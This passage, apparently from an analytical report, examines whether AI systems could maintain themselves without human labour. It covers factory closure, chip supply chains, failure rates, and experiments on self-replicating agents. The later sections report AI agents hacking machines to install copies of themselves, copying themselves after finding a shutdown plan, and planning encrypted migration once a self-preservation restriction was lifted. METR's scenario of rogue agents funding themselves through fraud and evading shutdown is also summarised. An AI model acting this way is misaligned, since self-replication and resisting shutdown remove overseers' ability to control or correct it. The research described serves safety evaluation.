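The most detailed plan for getting from imported machines to full closure is *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), from a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The first machines on the Moon would be too few and too light to copy themselves. They would use poor materials to build a second generation more primitive than the first, roughly comparable to machines of the 1700s, and later generations would improve on it. Operators on Earth would control the early generations, and the robots would gradually take over control.

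In Metzger and colleagues' model, industry could reach full closure after about 20 years with as little as 12 tonnes landed from Earth. By then it would have 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, it could have as many as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on the assumed speed of manufacturing. The group calls its assessment very rough, and it omits the cost of developing the technology.

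Turyshev recalculated the output of the first set of machines in a published plan of this type. The set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes eight printers. If each printer makes half a kilogram an hour and runs 70% of the time, they make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, so the set prints its own mass in under four months. If each makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, runs 40% of the time and produces usable parts only 80% of the time, the total falls to 2.24 tonnes of usable parts a year. The set would then need nearly three and a half years to print its own mass, even if it could put all of those parts to use. Many machines would need major repairs in that time.

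### The cost of the missing 4%

If a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, the top of the range in the early studies, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. The 1,023 new factories weigh 102,300 tonnes but need only 4,092 tonnes of imports, which greatly reduces transport costs if they are charged by weight. But half of those imports go into the last doubling, and ten more doublings would take about 4.2 million tonnes. Metzger and colleagues eventually want full closure for this reason. They calculate that within a few decades, an exponentially growing industry would need so many chips that they would cost too much to launch, despite their small size.

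The 96% figure is a misleading measure of dependence, however. Suppose the missing 4 tonnes are electronic controllers that a factory can't run without. If imports stop, the existing factories can still make steel frames and pipes, but they can't complete another factory once their stock of controllers runs out. Growth then falls from one doubling a year to zero. The same would happen if a factory made 99.9% of its mass but couldn't make some other essential part.

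The existing factories then start to shut down as well. If a tenth of the remaining controllers fail each year, about 490 of the 1,024 factories are still running after 7 years and about 125 after 20. Taking controllers from idle factories doesn't help, because a factory is idle only if its controller has failed.

### The condition for persistence

In general, let *N* be the number of working factories, *b* the number of new factories that each one builds per year, and *δ* the fraction that fails each year. Then *N* changes at a rate of (*b* − *δ*)*N* per year. The stock persists only if *b* is at least *δ*, so each factory must build at least one replacement, on average, before it fails. In the example, *b* is 0 and *δ* is 0.1.

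Turyshev applies the same condition to each type of equipment. If *K* is the working stock of one type, *P* is the amount newly put into service each year, and *δ* is the fraction permanently lost, the stock changes at a rate of *P* − *δK*. Every essential type must satisfy *P* ≥ *δK*, and a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of electronics. The condition applies to fully dependent systems as well as fully independent ones, because *P* can come from imports. An AI production stack meets it today with the help of human work. A self-sufficient one would have to meet it with *P* coming entirely from its own machines.

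Repair lowers *δ*. If technicians or robots can restore nine out of ten failed controllers, the rate of permanent loss in the example falls from 10% to 1% a year, and half of the factories are still running after almost 70 years. A large stock of spares would also delay the decline, but neither repair nor spares would turn it into growth.

Losses also limit how large a stock can become. In Turyshev's main example, supplying 3,000 tonnes a year equips a settlement in 9 years if nothing wears out, and in about 13 years at the wear rate he assumes. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its target, because losses grow to equal new supply first. A factory that must also make products for customers faces the same limit, since only the output it reinvests in itself counts towards *P*. A factory that makes its own mass in a year and loses 10% of its equipment annually must keep a tenth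 of its output to stay the same size.

Parts also have to work. Turyshev considers a case in which 2% of parts have a dangerous defect, and inspection catches 99% of the defective parts but wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. About 1 in 5,000 accepted parts is then defective, so a batch of 1,000 has an 18.6% chance of containing at least one defective part. If the same rates applied to NASA's million-part seed, each copy would contain about 200 defective parts. Such a factory would have to tolerate many faults or test its parts much more thoroughly, and it would need to make the testing equipment too.

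*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI system's dependence on resources that people control is "neither binary nor permanent", because it can decline in stages as closure increases. This is true of how much the system imports and how long it could last on its stocks, but it could keep going indefinitely only once it could make every essential part itself. The paper also accepts that for most of the transition, such a system would benefit from Earth's economy and might strongly depend on it.

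### Why electronics come last

Chips are at the top of most lists of vitamin parts because they are light and their production equipment is heavy. Freitas and Merkle quote an observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. They estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains. For a small factory, it is much easier to import the ounces than to build and maintain the tons. (Freitas and Merkle think this reasoning would not apply to microscopic machines that assembled products atom by atom.)

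The equipment also needs inputs that are hard to make. Project Dyson lists high-purity gases, vacuum chambers, precision optics, extremely clean rooms and the extreme ultraviolet light sources used to print the finest circuits. Each of these adds new types of part to the list of what must be made, and many of the machines that make them need chips themselves.

The 1980 study was optimistic about chip-making. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* puts the chip plant at 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts, although a summary table in the main report allows only 3 tonnes for electronics. If 7 tonnes were enough, full closure in chips would take up only 7% of the seed's mass. But the figure came from a personal communication and applied to the much simpler chips of the time. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the lunar industry imports complete electronic units at first and then only the chips, which are not made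 on the Moon until the fifth generation. They expect one laboratory to supply the entire Moon, so each site wouldn't need its own chip plant. They also predict that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. This is the least supported step in their plan, since it rests mainly on the expectation that robots will keep improving.

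The alternative is to design machines that need less. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product. For each element, this is the element's share of the product, divided by its share of the soil and then by the extraction efficiency. The soil is 6.8% aluminium but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. At 93% efficiency, supplying the aluminium for a kilogram of product that is half aluminium takes about 8 kilograms of soil, while supplying the copper for a kilogram of product that is just 1% copper takes about 750 kilograms. The team therefore planned for the lunar factory to use aluminium wire.

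The same calculation for whole factories shows that using fewer elements greatly reduces the soil needed. A factory built from the 84-element mixture that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. With the 18 elements on the NASA team's list, it would need 45 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for the first 90% of the mass, and almost all the remaining soil would be needed for the last 10%. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about machines on the Moon today, and recommends common minerals and "simplicity over sophistication".

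Simpler parts are usually less efficient, but the persistence condition shows why they might still be the better choice. A sophisticated factory might copy itself every year using imported chips, while a crude one takes three years but makes everything it needs. Ignoring failures, after 15 years of uninterrupted imports, one sophisticated factory would have become 32,768 and one crude factory would have become 32. If imports stopped at the start, the sophisticated factory could not copy itself at all, while the crude one would still reach 32. A designer who expects trade to continue would therefore choose the sophisticated design, unless independence mattered more.

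This choice is harder for an AI system than for a mining robot. Simple, slow chips can control a furnace or a motor, but today's large AI models run on some of the most advanced chips available. If such a model supplied the factory's information closure, the factory would have to make advanced chips, or its designers would have to find a way to run the model on much simpler ones.

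## What AI systems need from people today

Today's most capable AI models depend on chips from one of the longest supply chains in industry, and the critics base their case on AI's dependence on the people who work along it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and conclude that without human inputs AI systems are "incapable of maintaining themselves". This is true today, but how strongly it supports the critics' case depends on what people do at each stage and how long the machines would keep running without them.

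### From quartz to wafer

The silicon in a chip comes from quartz, a common mineral. The crucible in which the refined silicon melts is made from a much rarer grade of quartz. A machine dips a seed crystal into the melt, at over 1,400°C, and slowly pulls it up while turning it, forming a cylindrical ingot. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* explains that a less pure crucible would leach impurities into the silicon. Each crucible can be used only once, so ingot makers need a constant supply.

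Most of the quartz for crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Goodin (2026) counts two producers there in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary. They mine rock that contains quartz, feldspar and mica, then crush, wash and sort it before purifying the quartz with further physical, chemical and heat treatment. People operate and repair the machines that dig and crush the rock. At least one of the companies sends its product overseas for more processing.

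Spruce Pine supplies roughly 70–90% of the quartz for crucibles, according to the American Ceramic Society. CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* reports that three producers, two operating in the United States and one in China, accounted for about 85% of all high-purity quartz shipments in 2023. The figures cover different markets, but supply is very concentrated in both.

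This dependence is partly a matter of price. Goodin finds no economic substitute for most uses, but factories can grow suitable quartz crystals. In 2025 these cost about $200,000 a tonne, against at most $12,000 for natural quartz. China also announced new reserves of over 35 million tonnes that year, although in early tests they were less pure than Spruce Pine's. If Spruce Pine closed, chips would probably become scarcer and more expensive for a while. Neither alternative would be available if miners everywhere stopped work.

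Wafer makers slice the ingots into thin discs and polish them. Five companies earned about 82% of the revenue in 2023, according to MarketPublishers' sales listing for the report *Global Silicon Wafer Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*, which is not the strongest source. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also lists five main wafer suppliers in its 2025 annual report and periodically audits each one's quality system. AI needs wafers for both processors and memory, and SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, credits AI with strong demand for both in 2025.

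### The machines that print the circuits

Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. In each machine, laser pulses strike up to 60,000 tiny droplets of tin a second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so mirrors with more than 100 layers have to steer it to the wafer. One current model can print 230 wafers an hour.

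ASML employs over 44,000 people and gets about 80% of its parts from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Many parts come from only one supplier. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT makes all the lenses and mirrors, and ASML warns that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not make them for a long time.

The machines also need people throughout their working lives. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the day of Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Arizona. At 7 a.m. he reads the night team's report on problems from the last 12 hours. Other engineers work on the machine while he studies its data remotely and plans the repair. If they can't solve the problem, they call in specialists in particular modules, such as the stages that position the wafer. On-site teams resolve about 95% of problems, and a regional network helps with the rest.

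AI already helps ASML predict failures and diagnose faults, using data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. But the company says that complex systems such as EUV machines "still rely heavily on human expertise", and that its engineers check the AI's diagnoses. This is more credible because it comes from an article promoting ASML's use of AI.

### Inside a chip factory

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls TSMC the world's largest maker of advanced AI processors. Its factories are highly automated. A transport system carries wafers from machine to machine, and AI-assisted software decides which batch goes where. Other programs look for defects on the wafers and for signs that equipment is about to fail. TSMC is also developing a system to restart the transport system faster after an earthquake.

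Even so, TSMC employed 90,557 people at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, who include its engineers. Over the year, its revenue grew by 32%, its number of technicians by 2% and its number of professionals by 10%. Revenue is a crude measure of output because prices change, and many of the new professionals may work on research or new factories. Still, judging by these figures, automation seems to have replaced more manual work than expert work so far.

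In September 2025, a promotional article in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, still described the "lights-out" chip factory, which would run with nobody inside, as a future goal. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss why chip factories still have staff. Lee, who says he doesn't know the industry well, expects that automation has already taken over most of the routine tasks. He thinks people remain because machines sometimes need fixing, including in the middle of the night.

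People also build the factories. TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Finished processors must then be packaged, a step in which TSMC mounts several chips and stacks of fast memory on a shared base. Packaging has become a bottleneck for AI chips, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*. TSMC evidently expects to need more packaging engineers, since it plans a training base for them in Kaohsiung.

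### From the factory to the data centre

Transport is much less concentrated than chipmaking. Many airlines, shipping lines and road hauliers could carry processors, but nearly all of them need pilots, crews or drivers. Workers fit the processors into servers and the servers into racks. At the data centre, electricians and technicians connect the racks to power, network cables and cooling pipes.

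Once the servers are running, software handles most interruptions. One training run on 16,384 processors, described in Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 language models, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Software handled all but three without significant help from staff. Software can work round a broken processor, but technicians have to replace it. They also replace pumps, fans, filters and batteries, and repair leaks in the cooling system.

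The electricity depends on a much larger workforce, who supply fuel, repair lines and run power stations. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, claims that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Its example is farming, where combine harvesters would sit idle without operators. Electricity output would reach zero only after a delay, since a solar panel or a hydroelectric turbine may keep generating for some time unattended. The length of such delays determines what would happen to AI if people stopped work.

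### What the manuals leave out

Some of the skill in these jobs is tacit knowledge, which people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know specific things, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

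Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge there is, but the companies' reports contain some hints. ASML writes that engineers with the skills it needs are scarce, and that it usually can't hire them from other industries. As its products become more complex, new and experienced staff take longer to learn them. TSMC gives its employees an average of 90 hours of training a year, and plans their development on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and 10% from courses. This split is a popular rule of thumb in management, so it reflects how TSMC organises training more than how much of the knowledge is tacit.

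Other evidence suggests that people could write down much of what they know. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about seven for each current employee. Each is on record, even if no textbook contains it. TSMC is also turning its manufacturing experience into standard software procedures, and ASML's engineers share what they learn in libraries that chatbots can search. In Lee's scenario, the survivors have only textbooks. With the companies' internal records they would probably need less time, though his "decades" is a guess, and any shorter estimate would also be a guess.

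Tacit knowledge matters most for making new chips and for unusual repairs. Chips that already work can run without experts present, so AI systems would not stop immediately if those experts were gone.

### If everyone stopped work

If everyone in the world stopped work tomorrow, and AI systems had only the robots and control software in use today, the supply of new chips would end almost immediately because machines would develop faults and deliveries would stop. Existing chips could keep running models until something else failed. The times below are rough estimates based on how the equipment works.

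| What fails | Why | When |
|---|---|---|
| Production of new chips | Faults go unrepaired and supplies stop arriving | Within hours or days |
| The electricity grid | Fuel runs short, or a fault spreads and nobody restarts the system | Probably within days, perhaps weeks in places with plenty of hydropower |
| A data centre's backup power | Batteries last for minutes, and diesel tanks often for a day or two | Soon after the grid fails |
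| Cooling | Pumps and fans lose power or break down | With the power, or earlier |
| Long-distance networks | Backup supplies at exchanges and cable stations run out | Hours or days after the grid fails |
| Stored data | Drives wear out or slowly lose their contents | Over years |
| Chips | Individual processors and memory fail | Over years |

The grid comes early in this order because it needs constant attention. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls can correct small differences, but operators plan which power stations will run, and crews repair damaged lines. Coal-fired stations need people to move coal from the stockpile, and gas-fired stations depend on pipelines, whose compressors break down. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, but shuts itself down if conditions go outside safe limits. Each shutdown puts more strain on the stations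 that are still running.

A grid can also fail much faster than it recovers. On 28 April 2025 most of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and engineers worked into the next morning to restore it. In the scenario there would be no engineers to restore power. Data centres would switch to their batteries and then to diesel generators, but nobody would refill the tanks.

Cooling could fail even while the power stayed on. A hall full of AI servers can overheat within minutes if its coolant stops flowing, and the processors then shut down to prevent damage. A data centre with its own solar panels and large batteries would avoid the fuel problem, but a blocked filter or failed pump could still stop it. The network would also break up. Ships repair well over a hundred undersea cable faults every year, and without those repairs even cables that still had power would gradually stop carrying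 data.

The chips would last much longer. If a constant fraction *f* of them fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. The Llama 3 run gives a rough, and by now dated, value for *f*. Meta attributed 220 of the interruptions to faulty processors or their memory. That is 1.3% of the 16,384 processors in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At 9%, a data centre that starts with 100,000 working chips would have:

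- 91,000 after one year
- about 62,000 after five years
- about 39,000 after ten years
- about 15,000 after twenty years

Half the chips would have failed after a little over seven years. Servers would be affected sooner than single chips, because a typical AI server contains eight processors. After one year, only 0.91^8, or 47%, of the servers would still have all eight working. Software could keep using the remaining processors at reduced capacity, but without technicians, nobody could combine the good parts of two damaged servers into one that works.

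The 9% figure probably overstates permanent losses, since some of those processors may have needed only a restart. If two thirds of them did, *f* would be 3%, and half the chips would still work after nearly 23 years. Newer chips may be more or less reliable than the ones Meta used, and failure rates change as chips age. Hard drives fail less often at first. Backblaze, a cloud-storage company, reported that about 1.6% of its drives failed in 2024, but it replaces its old drives, which nobody would do in a deserted data centre.

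None of these uncertainties changes the order in which things would fail. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, it would take more than a thousand times longer for half of them to fail than for a two-day diesel tank to run out. Most of the chips would still work when the power went off, and chips that are switched off wear out very slowly. AI systems would first lack the daily work of keeping electricity and coolant flowing, which requires much less rare skill than making chips. Chipmaking skills would matter later, when the chips needed replacing.

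### How many people does it take?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She says she doesn't know the number and wants someone to map the whole AI production stack to find out. Lee doesn't dispute the guess, but neither offers a calculation.

Published workforce figures can't confirm Cotra's estimate. TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people, little more than 1% of even ten million. If Cotra is right, almost everyone AI depends on works elsewhere, whether for the thousands of other suppliers, in mines, ports and power stations, or producing what all those workers need to live. The total therefore depends mainly on which workers are counted, and the same boundary problem arises in deciding whether the economy produces itself.

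The number of people AI systems need also depends on what counts as needing someone. Suppose a power station has 200 staff and sends a tenth of its electricity to data centres. An accountant might assign 20 of the staff to AI, but 20 people could not run the station, so the number AI could not survive without is closer to 200. At TSMC, a proportional share could instead be too high. The company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and one that made only AI chips could manage with fewer people.

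Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. This is harder to answer than a question about employment, because it requires knowing who could take over from whom. It also needs a time limit. Over a week, the count might include almost everyone who designs or makes chips, since data centres could run almost as usual without them, but over twenty years it would include far fewer of them. In a separate essay, Cotra distinguishes keeping existing infrastructure going from making more copies, and these would also need separate counts.

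Lee thinks a few thousand people would be far too few to support AI, partly because they would be needed in so many places. If AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, Lee points out, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't, even if the machines do 99% of the work. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people who each work 40 hours. If AI depended on 10,000 sites (an invented number), and each needed only one person on duty at a time, it would need 42,000 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness or the people who supply their food.

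Cotra suggests finding out how physically automated TSMC and power stations are now, and which tasks people and robots do at each stage. Job titles would not show this, so researchers could record every time someone had to step in during an ordinary month, what skill it took, and how long the site could have run if nobody had come. They could also learn some of this from strikes and holidays. Chip factories might refuse to share such records because the records would reveal much about their methods, but researchers could reasonably begin with power stations and data centres. Cotra wants the count repeated over time, because a single total would not show whether the number of people AI needs is falling.

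## AI agents that copy themselves and pay their own way

An AI agent doesn't need its own technicians or power station if it can rent a computer that someone else powers and maintains. Most experiments on self-maintaining AI have therefore been about software. To keep going without its developer, an agent would have to copy its weights to another machine, obtain money and computing power, and keep running for months. An agent may be good at one of these and bad at another, so it makes sense to test them separately. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), for example, grades models separately on whether they can create a running copy of themselves and on whether the copying persists across different computers.

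### Copying the weights

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely discussed tests, run at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers told two AI systems to replicate themselves on the computer the systems were using. Both systems could issue commands to the computer and ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, live copy that had the same functions as the original. The system based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. In one failed trial, a system trying to clear a conflict between programs shut down the one running its own model.

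Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems in ten trials each and report, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, that 11 of them copied themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The team mostly chose open-weight models because a commercial model such as GPT runs only on its developer's servers. An agent built on such a model could copy everything except the model itself, and the copy would stop working if the developer switched the servers off.

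In these trials, the systems had access to their own files and permission to copy them, and a short script could have done the same job. The trials show that fairly small models could already work out what a running copy needs and correct their own mistakes along the way, but not that a model could obtain weights that a company guards.

A 2026 study by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, made the task harder by requiring models to break into the computers first. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports these success rates:

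| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in one year. The 81% figure is for Claude, which installed a different company's public model rather than itself. The researchers had planted security flaws in every target. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks that even moderate monitoring on a company network would make the results much less alarming.

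An agent that can copy itself also won't necessarily make too many copies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of an online service and let them add copies of it when demand rose. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both succeeded in all ten trials, but Claude created 20 copies in total and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen created 66 and exceeded it every time. The paper concludes that more than half of the models tend towards "uncontrolled self-replication" under pressure. That conclusion is too strong for this test, because the agents added copies with an ordinary command on machines they had been given to manage, so creating too many looks more like ordering too many servers than like escaping.

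### Exact copies do not evolve

Copying a weight file exactly is easy, but Hintze points out that a population of exact copies has no variation for natural selection to work on. In his experiments with tiny models that mutated their own weights, 12 populations independently disabled the line of code that caused the mutations, and from then on every child was identical to its parent.

The alternative is for a model to train a child model from scratch. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use, training the child on text that the parent generated. After about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre processor, the child beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the parent did. Hintze estimates that training a hundred better children on a single consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

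An agent that could copy its file would therefore have little reason to reproduce any other way. The copies would share every weakness, so a trick that disabled one might disable them all. They could still develop different notes, tools and instructions, which a successful agent could pass on to its own copies. Hintze also suggests that a model could copy its weights and train the copy further on material it had collected, but he did not test this.

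### Getting money and computing power

The UK AI Security Institute has a set of tests called RepliBench for the skills an agent would need to spread across the internet. They cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying itself onto new machines and keeping access to them. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

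The Fudan results seem to conflict with this because the Fudan systems started with access to everything they needed. The AI Security Institute found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues describe systems that copied themselves during an unrelated task after coming across a plan to shut them down, though the researchers had set up that situation. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, because the tasks are simplified.

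Obtaining money once is easier than earning it steadily. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a later version that simulates a full year.

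Real customers were harder to deal with. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and answered customers, and people restocked the shelves. It gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic reported that later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. A profitable shop would support an agent only if the profit also covered the cost of running the model.

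### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* tested whether agents could pay that cost themselves. In the spring of 2026, researchers in Tokyo set up six agents based on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They gave the agents no task except to continue existing. Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The agents had long-term memory, internet access and ways to pay for things, and could change how often they woke up.

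At first, one agent woke every five minutes, even at night, at a cost of a few cents each time. It spent most of its daily budget waking up when it had nothing to do, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had written and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned, and it was equal to a third of one day's allowance. Meanwhile, one agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and the group designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new machine if the others agreed that its host had failed.

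*OpenLife* gives two reasons for the poor earnings. The agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, and the internet has barriers to non-human users, such as phone verification. People had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures. The agents were also easy to mislead. One accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who sent it.

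The experiment had no control group, and the researchers kept changing the system while it ran. The agents started many more activities on their own after the researchers removed a default instruction against self-preservation, but other changes happened around the same time. Companies have released stronger models since, so the $5 is a poor guide to what agents could earn now. The result is better evidence that an agent can be skilled, busy and highly motivated by its instructions and still fail to cover its costs.

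### When an agent persists and when it multiplies

Let *r* be an agent's daily income, *c* its daily computing bill and *k* the cost of setting up another copy. The agent persists if *r* is at least *c*. If *r* exceeds *c*, it can pay for a copy every *k*/(*r* − *c*) days.

A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B can run on one H200. Hintze gives a price of $100 to $200 for two days on an H200, so suppose that *c* is $75 a day. Suppose also that each new copy needs a reserve of ten days' rent, so *k* is $750.

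| Daily income | Result |
|---|---|
| $60 | The agent loses $15 a day and uses up a $750 reserve in 50 days |
| $75 | It persists but never multiplies |
| $90 | It pays for a copy every 50 days |
| $150 | It pays for a copy every 10 days |

If every copy also earned $90 a day, one agent would become 128 after 350 days. At $150 a day, there would be 34 billion after the same period, but the copies would run out of customers long before then. If the whole market for their work is worth $9,000 a day, 100 agents can earn $90 each. With 120 agents, income falls to $75 each and growth stops.

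Like factories, these agents persist only if they are copied at least as fast as they are lost. An agent that earns $90 a day sets up 0.02 copies a day, so the population shrinks if hosting companies and the police remove more than 2% of it daily.

The $75 goes to a company that owns the processor, which spends it on electricity, cooling, technicians' wages and eventually a new processor made by other people. The agent pays for a small share of the work that keeps the AI production stack going, but does none of the physical work itself. Its money is useful only while people accept it. If they stopped working, an agent with a million dollars would go offline at about the same time as one with nothing, because neither could get anyone to refill a backup generator's diesel tank.

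### Autopoiesis redefined for programs

Some researchers still argue that a program can be autopoietic if one defines its components suitably. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* makes this argument most explicitly. It describes Minary, a system that averages scores from several evaluators. Minary records how far each evaluator was from the average and uses a running version of this record to adjust that evaluator's next score. The item being scored affects all the evaluators equally, so its effect cancels out of the record. The paper concludes that internal processes alone produce the record, and that Minary therefore produces itself.

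This depends on treating the record as the program's counterpart to a cell's proteins. The paper anticipates the objection that updating numbers isn't production. It replies that a program has no other components to produce, and that a stricter standard would rule out computational autopoiesis altogether, "since no running process produces its own substrate". (A company called Autopoetic supported the work, and a patent is pending.)

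The reply amounts to a concession to critics of superintelligence scenarios, because this definition leaves out the code, chips and power that a program would lose without people. Even within the software, the case for autopoiesis is doubtful. The paper proves that the record settles, on average, at values that depend on the evaluators' competencies, and Minary doesn't produce the evaluators. By this standard, almost any program that keeps a running average of its own errors would come close to being autopoietic.

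*OpenLife* describes a more interesting loop, in which agents rewrite the files that define their identity and how they act the next time they run. The paper still claims "neither closure nor autopoiesis", which seems right.

### More like a virus or a firm than a cell

A self-copying agent resembles a virus because both are patterns copied by machinery they did not make and do not repair. The comparison fits best when an agent takes over computers without permission, since the computers' owners then have good reason to remove it.

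An agent that pays its bills is closer to a firm than to a virus. It sells something customers want and buys supplies it can't make, and its suppliers gain from keeping it as a customer. It can also fail while all its equipment still works, if customers stop buying. Whether it behaves like a virus or a firm, the agent does not make its own working parts the way a cell does.

Such an agent could still do harm. The smallpox virus could not make proteins without a human cell, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, had no intelligence and made no hardware, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as warning that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because its copies could be running on thousands of machines in different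 countries.

But a capable model is much harder to hide than a worm. A worm fits on any computer, while even Qwen3.6-27B needs a high-end processor, and the strongest models need many. Hintze therefore thinks it would be easy to detect a current large model spreading in secret, although better hardware and algorithms could change that.

### How large could a population become?

In 2024 METR, which evaluates AI systems, analysed what it calls rogue replication, in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, buy computing power and multiply. The scenario starts when someone steals, leaks or publishes a model's weights. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

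Fraud was one possible source of income. METR estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for scams in which criminals impersonate business contacts by email. An income of $200 million would rent about 7,300 processors for a year at $75 a day each. That is less than half the number Meta used for the Llama 3 training run, so the operation would be small for an AI company, though huge for a criminal enterprise. Each processor could run several agents at once, so the income could plausibly support thousands of agents. Supporting millions of agents would require far more income or much cheaper computing.

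METR considered what might limit rogue AI agents. Those doing honest work would compete with legitimate businesses, which increasingly use AI themselves and don't have to hide. Rogue agents might also be unable to buy the best chips openly, because they would not be lawful organisations, though they might obtain some illegally or make do with weaker ones. But METR thought the authorities would struggle to shut down a population spread over many hidden groups of computers.

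How quickly people could remove such agents would depend heavily on where the agents ran. If most of them rented processors from a few large cloud companies, those companies could close the accounts as soon as they identified them. If the agents ran on thousands of privately owned machines in dozens of countries, no single company or government could remove them all, and any copy that people missed could multiply again.

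## Replacing human labour along the whole supply chain

An AI agent that rents a processor relies on people to make, power and repair the hardware, however much money the agent has. That dependence would end only if machines did the work at every essential stage, from the mine to the data centre. Informed estimates of when this might happen differ by as much as forty years, mainly because people disagree about robots.

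### AI that could go on without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone to forecast in place of "artificial general intelligence", a term she thinks has become too vague. She means a set of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots supporting them that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, constrained only by hard physical limits, if every human suddenly died. Her definition is stricter than the persistence condition for factories, which requires only that new equipment keep pace with losses. The AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids.

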